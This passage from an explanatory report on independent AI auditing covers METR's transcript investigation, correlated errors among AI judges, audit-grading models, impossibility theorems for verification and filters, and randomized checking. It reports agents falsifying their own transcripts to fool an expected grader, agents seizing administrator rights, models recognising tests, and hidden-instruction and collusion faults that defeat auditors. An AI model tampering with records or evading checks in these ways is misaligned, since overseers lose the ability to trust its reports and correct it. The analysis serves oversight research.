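OpenAI invited METR back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. When METR repeated its test, it matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set and found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. This test was probably the strongest part of the investigation. Both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, but anyone who wanted to hide an agent would have had to remove it from both. METR also learned from the test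 that it needed more data, which it would not have learned from an assurance by OpenAI that the first set was representative.

The falsified entries took longer to find. The agents wanted to change their transcripts because they expected an automated grader to read them and check that the agents had done their tasks as intended. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so expecting an audit was enough to give the agents a reason to tamper with the evidence. METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in changing their transcripts. In the cases it saw, their stated aim was always to fool the grader, not a human reader.

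METR's first searches for deception missed the falsification completely. During the third visit, the investigators found some examples while following up the results of an earlier search, so they added a search specifically for tampering. By analyzing its results further, they found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total. That search also missed cases, including one in the transcript of the agent that had started the message board, so METR expects the true proportion to be somewhat higher. It thinks cases were missed mainly because the tampering was often too complex for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow.

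The discovery depended on OpenAI agreeing to a third visit. After the first visit, METR had offered to finish with the data it already had, as long as it could describe the gaps. If the investigation had ended before the third visit, METR would probably have treated the transcripts as an accurate record of what the agents did.

METR reasonably argues that more serious falsification is unlikely. The small tests it found were far from tampering that could erase its own traces, and if agents had got that far, some intermediate attempts should have turned up. This argument is weaker because the searches had already missed the small tests.

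The investigators also could not be sure that the message board was intact. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and it thought they had little reason to delete any, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from those last days. A tamper-evident log, which reveals any later change, would have made this easier to settle. The investigators also could not question the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had redacted nothing from individual transcripts, and they noticed no evidence to the contrary.

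In Anthropic's tests, the evidence is the model's own behaviour, which the model may change if it realises it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests, the model readily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real work inside the company. Anthropic suspects that it picked up on small habits of style and storytelling in the AI-written text, which are hard to remove even with careful instructions. The ratings were less accurate for sessions that began with long stretches of real work. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour changed only modestly, so the problem may not yet have distorted the results much. Still, using AI to write tests can make them easier to recognise, regardless of who judges the answers.

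Mythos Preview's review of the draft assessment had a problem with its sources too. Anthropic gave the model access to many internal discussion channels to compare the draft with what staff had been saying. In an early attempt, the model found its own review of the previous assessment there and produced a very similar one. It started afresh only after Anthropic asked it to avoid such material. The model's old conclusions had become part of the evidence for its new review, though a human reviewer might also be tempted to reuse last year's report.

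### Who should pay, and who may publish

The terms METR obtained are better than most. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers allow deeper access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

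The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor depends more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the next level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. The top level would allow an auditor to rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider both it and the third level infeasible for now. The reasoning METR saw went well beyond public information, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word that it was unredacted.

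The levels mainly measure how much an auditor must trust the developer. They are less informative about how much the auditor must trust the AI system itself, which was the more pressing problem in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have been completely honest and METR would still have received transcripts that the agents had falsified.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on ways to fund auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms, to stop developers shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The paper argues for private auditing, and its many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI companies. These staff have relevant experience, but also an interest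 in the outcome.

If developers can choose their auditors, they will tend to prefer quick and cheap ones, and a firm that keeps finding problems may lose its clients. Credit rating agencies had much the same incentive. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they propose regulating the market for audits. Auditors would need accreditation, and a non-profit body would oversee them and be able to withdraw it. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. They prefer this to leaving all the work to governments, which may lack the expertise, staff and flexibility to do it.

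Accreditation would make it riskier for an auditor to please a client with careless work. It would do less to relieve time pressure, because developers will still want an answer before they release a model. It also would not guarantee that auditors use tools independent of the developer. Licensed firms with no financial ties to a developer could all still use that developer's model to read its logs. To prevent this, an overseer's standards would have to cover auditors' software as well as their conduct and finances.

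The dispute over publication is partly about legitimate secrets. Training details may be commercially valuable, and a full account of a security failure could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence over the conclusions. A regulator with the full report could check whether the redactions hid anything important. That would be a stronger safeguard than a statement from an auditor that hopes the company will invite it back.

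Brundage and colleagues also propose AI-written summaries or analyses of material that is too sensitive for the auditor to see directly. This could persuade developers to open more of their records. But if the developer's model writes the summaries, the auditor relies on the developer for both the evidence and the tool that reads it, and cannot check one against the other.

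## How much does a shared origin weaken a check?

An auditor who uses a developer's own model to read the developer's records gets a second opinion that may repeat the mistakes of the first. How much this weakens the check depends on how often the two opinions are wrong about the same things. Long before AI systems audited anything, software engineers were measuring this overlap in programs that different people had written separately.

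In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. This was meant to make critical software safer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

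Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed.

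Being taught at the same university did not explain the common faults, because they appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, but it showed that people working separately can still make the same mistakes.

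A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programs picked at random:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average failure rate, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, many programmers mishandle the same inputs, even if they have never met. Using an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

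Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the students' experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. These shared failures occurred across both languages and agent systems. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though Knight and Leveson had thought that the same specification was not at fault. If Ron and colleagues are right, the specification is itself a shared component, and changing the model does not remove it.

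Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131, and over two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. So a check that is partly correlated with the thing it checks is still useful, but an auditor who assumes the two are independent will badly overestimate how useful it is.

### Putting a number on shared misses

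In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is one in which several components fail for the same reason. Such failures can defeat the purpose of a backup. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on them. A standard measure is the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a backup pump fails ten times, and in three of those cases the main pump fails for the same reason, β is 0.3.

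Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to audits. Suppose an agent misses a fault with probability p_A, and the AI model auditing it misses the fault with probability p_B. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and, for two equally accurate systems, 1 if they always coincide. Then:

P(both miss) = p_A·p_B + ρ·√(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

For a panel of n checkers whose misses all have the same correlation with one another, the number of independent checkers that would carry the same information is:

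n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If nine checkers provide only as much information as two independent votes, as one study of AI judges found, the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.44. If an agent and its auditor each miss 10% of faults and their errors have that correlation, 4.9% of faults get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The auditor then catches about half of the faults the agent misses, whereas an independent auditor would catch 90%. Adding more checkers of the same kind improves the vote little, because the effective number of independent votes, n_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3 here.

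### Nine judges, two votes

The figure of two votes comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine language models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had answers from 100 people, and the most common human answer counted as correct.

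The nine-model panel had an effective size of 2.18 independent votes, with an average correlation of 0.391. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure of 0.44 comes from rounding the effective size to two. With 0.391, the auditor and agent above would miss the same 4.5% of faults. A majority vote of all nine models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

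Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only a little. It averaged 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

People disagreed on many of the items, so "wrong" sometimes only meant holding a minority view. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth 2.67 votes on the clearest items and 1.99 on a different test with fixed answers. Kohli also estimates that shared difficulty accounts for only 6.8% of the shortfall from 94%. That estimate deserves more caution, because Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a sentence can be easy for people but hard for every language model.

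The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol (the model that METR used to read the Hugging Face transcripts), Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. This suggests that METR would have gained less than one might hope by giving the transcripts to a rival developer's model, although choosing the better of two answers differs from looking for misconduct in a log.

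A weaker model can be the better second checker. Frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues' averages, put into the formula for joint misses, give these rough results:

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two frontier judges, each about 92% accurate | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One frontier judge and one open-weight judge that is 66% accurate | 3.6% | 35% |

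The mixed pair lets fewer errors through, even though one of its members is wrong a third of the time, but somebody has to settle over a third of the cases. An auditor with a few hundred payments to examine might accept that, but METR, which had six days and over a thousand transcripts, could not have.

The answer key can also share an origin with the judges. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of 13 AI judges, found that the average correlation between judges was 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the labels. The datasets differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at most, but it is a reason for auditors not to use answers written by a model to measure other models.

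None of these studies establishes why the errors coincide. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Its data could not separate shared training from other explanations, such as unstated marking conventions or reading the instructions too literally. An auditor needs to know the cause because replacing a model helps if the errors come from shared training, but not if they come from an ambiguous instruction.

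### Is there a floor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander go further and argue that some faults will get past any number of related checkers. They suppose that a fraction γ of faults defeats every checker with the same origin, and that each checker misses any other fault independently with probability q. The chance that a fault escapes k checkers is then:

P(escape) = γ + (1 − γ)·q^k

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but γ does not change. With a 10% miss rate and the correlation of 0.44, γ is about 4.6%. The escape rate is 4.65% with three checkers and 4.64% with nine. With two independent checkers, it would be 1%. Under this model, an auditor should buy one unrelated checker before buying any more related ones.

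Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, raised an objection that they report and accept. The correlation between pairs of checkers sets an upper limit on γ but cannot show that the escape rate has a floor. Toeda's alternative is that faults vary smoothly in difficulty, with none that every checker misses. This can match the results for one and two checkers exactly, but the escape rate falls to 3.2% with three checkers and 0.94% with nine, and keeps falling. Only panels of three or more can distinguish the two accounts.

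The published counts from Kohli's panel of nine judges favour Toeda's account. The judges were wrong 32.5% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.391. If the model with a floor were right, those two figures would put the floor at about 16%, and all nine judges would have been wrong together on at least that share of items. They were all wrong on only 5.1%, close to the 4.7% predicted by a smooth difficulty model fitted to the same two figures. That model also predicts that all nine would be right on 28.8% of items, and all nine were right on 29.0%.

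At least for this task, extra judges would probably keep finding errors if the auditor follows up every item that even one judge flags, instead of taking a vote. This would also produce more false alarms. Shared training could make an item hard for most models, so the close fit does not show that the difficulty lies in the sentences themselves. Nobody was trying to fool these judges, either. An attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family could create a real floor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's argument is strongest for that case.

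### Grading a whole audit

Related checkers are only one reason an audit can fail, so Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each of the three kinds of independence from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Principal (P) | Substrate (S) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | The provider's ordinary logs |
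| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee's side pays | Different vendor, model family and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned component, a separate data path, and fixed rules for the key checks | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

If a developer will not disclose what its model descends from, S can be no higher than 1. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because a single weakness is enough to allow an undeserved pass. A captured auditor will approve anything, a related checker misses what the agent missed, and altered records can support any claim. An audit therefore gets 0 if it runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of itself, even if the auditor works for the regulator.

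Ghanem and Al-Bander model an agent that handles invoices to see how much difference the grades might make. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent raising a flag, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and the model auditing it. The table gives the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault the agent missed.

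| Audit | P, S, E | Overall grade | Hidden instruction | Worst of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, unrelated tools, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
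| Outside firm, unrelated tools, hardware-backed records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated tools, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from inputs they chose, not from measurements. They assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, that β is 0.90 for a checker with the same origin as the agent and 0.05 for an unrelated one, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The 5.9% is that 60% multiplied by a 9.9% chance that the related model notices the fault. Other reasonable inputs give between 2.0% and 15.7%. The 77.3% is just as sensitive to the inputs, and drops to 45.8% if the unrelated tools are no better than another vendor's model at spotting hidden instructions and secret coordination. The zeros are more robust, but only because the model assumes that an ordinary log holds no trace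 of someone rewriting it.

The comparison is still useful for deciding what to buy. An internal team with unrelated tools does much better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family, even under the less generous assumption about the unrelated tools. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the lowest-grade rule. That internal team scores 1, while an outside firm that catches less scores 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that multiplying the three grades predicts the worst case slightly better. They keep the minimum because it is easy to read and, unlike an average, seldom makes an audit look stronger than it is. They also advise reading all three grades, which seems wiser than relying on either summary.

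The model leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors discover for themselves. METR's investigation shows how much the second omission matters. It would score 1 at most because it relied on OpenAI's logs and models, yet the investigators' own check with random messages revealed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. A low grade is a good reason to distrust an audit that reports no problems, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the problems an audit finds.

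### When nothing is shared

A person who rechecks the invoices by hand shares no components with the agent, so ρ is zero in the model of shared components. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this is an assumption about reviewers. A forged delivery receipt that fools the agent may well fool the person too. Knight and Leveson's students shared no components in this sense either, but their programs failed together ten times as often as they would have by chance.

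In Kohli's comparison of people and models, panels of ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. The human figure is probably too high, because the most common human answer was the standard of correctness, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as the right answer. The comparison still suggests that adding people to a panel of models brings in some independent judgement, but far less than the number of people would imply.

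Programs that follow fixed rules are different because they have no training to share. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a rule-based checker's misses were almost unrelated to those of AI judges, while the judges often missed the same things. But a rule-based program may still read its data through the same faulty connector as the agent. The person who wrote its rules may also have misunderstood the company's payment policy in the same way as the person who set up the agent, and no inventory of software would reveal that.

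Besides removing shared parts, auditors can combine checks that use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. They showed that such versions fail together less often, and that in theory they can do so even less often than if their failures were independent, when the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. For example, calling the supplier complements reading an invoice, because a forger's skill with documents is no help when the supplier says it never sent one. A second person reading the same invoice adds less, however independent that person is.

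Auditors would have to measure how much any particular pairing gains, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody has yet measured β for AI systems auditing other AI systems. They propose planting known faults in test agents and recording which ones each kind of auditor misses. That could work for common faults, but very rare ones present a problem that Butler and Finelli identified in software for NASA. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* shows that when failures have to be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can establish that two versions of a program fail independently.

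## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Where testing is not enough, an auditor might hope to prove that the invoice agent will never pay a supplier who delivered nothing. Several theorems limit what such proofs can achieve, but how far each theorem applies to real AI systems depends on its assumptions.

### Arbitrary programs

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that can run any computation and accept unlimited inputs, showing that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it behaves safely. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a checker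 can measure directly.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI. The only rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. One program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is true. The gatekeeper can understand every line of the program and still not know whether to allow it. A gatekeeper that could judge all programs of this kind could also solve Turing's problem.

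Watching a program can reveal that it has broken a prohibition like this one, but not that it never will. Two other rules are harder to check: that a program's output must not depend on a secret, and that it must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle proves that, for either rule, no checker can confirm every violation or every case of compliance.

These results rule out a single procedure that is right about every program. They do not prevent an auditor from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, if a program contains no instruction for making payments, an auditor can easily show that it will never make one.

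### Finite systems

Real computers have limited memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it runs for that many steps on a fixed input, it must have repeated a state, and after that it repeats the same loop forever. A checker could therefore settle any question about its behaviour by watching for long enough. But with only 300 bits of memory, that could take about 2 × 10^90 steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot do much better on some programs.

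A time limit on the programs does not remove the problem. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, it will be wrong about that program. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes run for about as long as the program is allowed to run. In such cases, running the program in isolation and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs takes about as much computation as checking it.

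Neural networks present a similar difficulty. In a ReLU network, a common and simple type, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Finding out whether any permitted input to such a network leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly check a proposed bad input, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in an earlier proof of this result and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

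The problem gets harder as the limits on a system loosen. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network only four units wide that repeatedly processes its own output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the table, "NEXP" marks problems that take exponential time in the worst case.

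| System | Limit | How hard it is to tell whether any input gives a certain result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ReLU network | Number of steps comparable to the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| Repeated ReLU network | Number of steps can be exponentially larger | NEXP-complete |
| Repeated ReLU network | None | Undecidable |
| Transformer | Input length comparable to the size of the problem | NP-complete |
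| Transformer | Input length can be exponentially larger | NEXP-complete |
| Transformer | Any input length, but numbers of fixed precision | Decidable, but at least as hard as any NEXP problem |
| Transformer | None | Undecidable |

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found that a small transformer can count so high that the shortest input it accepts may be astronomically long. Determining whether it accepts any input is therefore even harder than the NEXP problems above. But real models limit input length, so none could receive such an input. The NP-complete case is closer to practice, and although it is hard in the worst case, existing tools can often handle networks of moderate size.

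Gumbau Mezquita argues that the impossibility results still apply to a finite AI if it improves itself. A verifier may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment, but no algorithm can predict for every system whether it will still be safe after its next change. This argument is a good reason to audit a system again after each change, which makes the speed of auditing more important. But it does not make the problem undecidable for any actual machine, because a system that rewrites itself on fixed hardware still has a finite number of states.

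### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for verifying that AI systems are aligned can have all three of these properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system

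A system is "aligned" if it scores at least 1 − δ on some formally defined measure, where δ is a small tolerance. Agarwal points out that nobody has such a measure, but assumes one for the sake of argument.

According to the paper, a procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and speed. An exhaustive search can be sound and general, but it is slow. A check on a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. A score from a model trained on human preferences is fast and applies to every input, but may approve a misaligned system.

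Agarwal gives three arguments that the three properties cannot all hold together. The argument from intractability is the most convincing, and it is enough to establish the trilemma without the other two. A sound and general procedure would have to solve the verification problem for ReLU networks, which is NP-complete, so it could not always be fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow procedure that is sound and general.

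The argument from internal structure is much weaker. Agarwal says that two networks can give identical outputs on every input yet differ in alignment, so a verifier that treats them alike must be wrong about one of them. But two such networks would behave identically in every situation, including unfamiliar ones. The paper's evidence comes mostly from models that behaved alike in training or testing and then differed elsewhere, so their outputs were not identical on every input. The argument also contradicts the paper's condition that alignment depends only on what a system computes.

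The remaining argument is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems could agree on all of those but differ on others. This limits black-box testing, but it does not show that every fast verifier would fail. The paper defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, so a verifier could also read the weights, which would differ between the two systems.

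The paper itself notes that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even over a limited range of inputs, which is also a problem for the claim that limiting the inputs makes verification tractable. Its example is fast only because the network's size is fixed. A simpler way to be both sound and fast is to certify only systems that come with a short proof of safety and reject everything else, including some safe systems.

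Agarwal acknowledges that earlier work established each of the three limits separately, and stresses that the trilemma rules out comprehensive guarantees but not partial ones. The trilemma is a useful reminder to ask what any safety certificate gives up, but the part of it that is well established adds little to the hardness results it builds on.

### Filters outside the model

A company that does not trust a model might add a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful prompts or answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter works. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers in parallel.

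| Filter | What the theorem shows | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts and runs much faster than the model | For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from the harmless ones. | Time-lock puzzles exist. |
| Any efficient filter that screens prompts | The same is true if the attacker and the model share a secret key. | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. |
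| Any efficient filter that screens prompts | The same is true if the attacker knows the model's public key, even if the filter knows it too. | Public-key encryption exists. |
| Screens answers, and may run for longer than the model | For any model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but the filter cannot tell them apart from the first model's. | Time-lock puzzles exist. |
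| Rewrites prompts before the model sees them | There is a model and a source of prompts that still produce harmful answers after the filter's edits. | A watermark exists that survives the same kinds of edit. |

The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived but warn against dismissing them for that reason. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a weakness that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. Their warning is a fair one for auditors, because an attacker can deliberately look for the unusual case.

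The result about answers needs more caution, because Ball and colleagues choose the measure of harm as well as the model, so the theorem does not show that a filter would miss any particular harm people care about. They say that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter for answers is easy to build. They are more concerned about cases such as a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers.

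"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that a system's intelligence is inseparable from its judgement, and that filters outside a model's internals cannot make it safe. This goes further than the paper's theorems, which show that some models defeat certain filters. They do not show that filters are useless for other models, or that looking at a model's internals would be enough to make it safe.

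Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone with a trusted filter as capable as the model would still use the untrusted model. One reason is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. An auditor also has more freedom than a filter, which must decide before the model acts. A fast filter might miss an instruction hidden in an invoice, but the payment it causes will still appear on the bank statement.

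Shafi Goldwasser and other researchers showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone training a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

### Who verifies the verifier?

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) raises a more general problem. If a program checks a proof, someone has to check the program, and then someone has to check that person's work. The chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can fully verify. Yampolskiy concludes that because an AI system can act as a verifier, nobody can verify AI with complete certainty.

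The argument does rule out certainty, but it applies equally to mathematics and ordinary software, and people have good reason to trust much of both. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can keep raising the probability that a result is correct, and notes that his own argument is no more certain than any other. An auditor therefore needs to know how much confidence each extra check adds, which depends on whether the checks fail independently. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes, so adding similar verifiers could take a lot of resources and add very little confidence.

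Gumbau Mezquita's version of the regress depends on the claim that only a fully general AI could audit another. One of Pérez-Acle's results gives this some support. A checker that is always right about programs using a certain amount of memory needs roughly that much memory itself. But that result applies to a checker working without help, and the checker can be much simpler if the system being checked has to supply a proof. Engineers can also end the chain of checkers with a component small enough for people to inspect thoroughly, though they still have to trust the inspection.

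### How much room the theorems leave

Most of these theorems are about the worst case, which may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running the longest programs for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running programs of any length for at least 128 steps missed none. These figures exclude programs whose true status the simulation could not establish.

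This is encouraging for ordinary faults, but random programs do not try to deceive anyone. Some agents that METR investigated falsified their records because they expected a grader to read them. An auditor who suspects such behaviour cannot rely on the average case.

A better reply to the theorems is that people can choose what kinds of system to build. A gatekeeper does not have to judge every possible program if it can insist on programs that are easy to check. The Linux operating system does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that run in its core, by accepting only those that it can prove safe. This means it also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with a very crude rule, which approved only machines that had no forbidden action. Among all possible machines with three states, the rule approved 71.9% of the safe ones, but this fell to 47.3% with five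 states. A more sophisticated rule could approve more of them.

People can also enforce a rule while the system runs instead of predicting whether the system will obey it. The invoice company could have its payment software refuse any payment without a matching delivery receipt. Nobody would then need to prove that the agent never attempts such a payment. But the software would still pay out on a forged receipt, because it enforces only the written rule.

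It is harder to demand an easily verified design from the developer of a large language model, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of trained weights and nobody has a complete formal definition of how it should behave. It might be more practical to require the model's important work to be in a form that simple software can check, such as a program with a proof that the program stays within certain limits.

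### The three demands

Rice's theorem and undetectable backdoors limit coverage, because any general procedure or any efficient test will miss some faults. The results about finite machines and networks mainly limit speed. Agarwal's trilemma describes a tradeoff between the two, since a check that is right about every system cannot also be fast.

The filtering theorems concern a filter's speed and access, and they do not rule out external checks in general. The filters they cover fail because they run too fast, lack a secret key or cannot see inside the model, and a filter built by the developer would fail for the same reasons. The theorems would not apply to an outside auditor with full access to the weights.

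Yampolskiy's regress is the most relevant to the demand for separate origin, because it concerns what the last verifier depends on. It shows that some part of the trusted base will never be completely verified, but that part could still have an origin entirely separate from the audited system's. None of the theorems shows that an auditor must share a component with the system it audits.

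## Can a small checker verify work it could not produce?

A simple checker may be enough when a system has to supply evidence for its answers, and sometimes the answer itself is enough evidence. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer returns C as the product of two matrices (square grids of numbers), A and B. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods still take more than n² steps.

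Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper check in 1979, which Raskhodnikova explains in *Randomness in Computing* (2022). The auditor picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, and tests whether:

A(Br) = Cr

The check multiplies a grid by a list three times, which takes about 3n² ordinary multiplications. The two sides always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer claims that the last number is 51. There are four possible lists:

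| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Two of the four lists reveal the error. The same reasoning applies to larger grids. If some entry of C is wrong, switching the number in r that multiplies it between 0 and 1, while keeping the rest of r fixed, changes the gap between the two sides. The gap therefore cannot be zero for both values.

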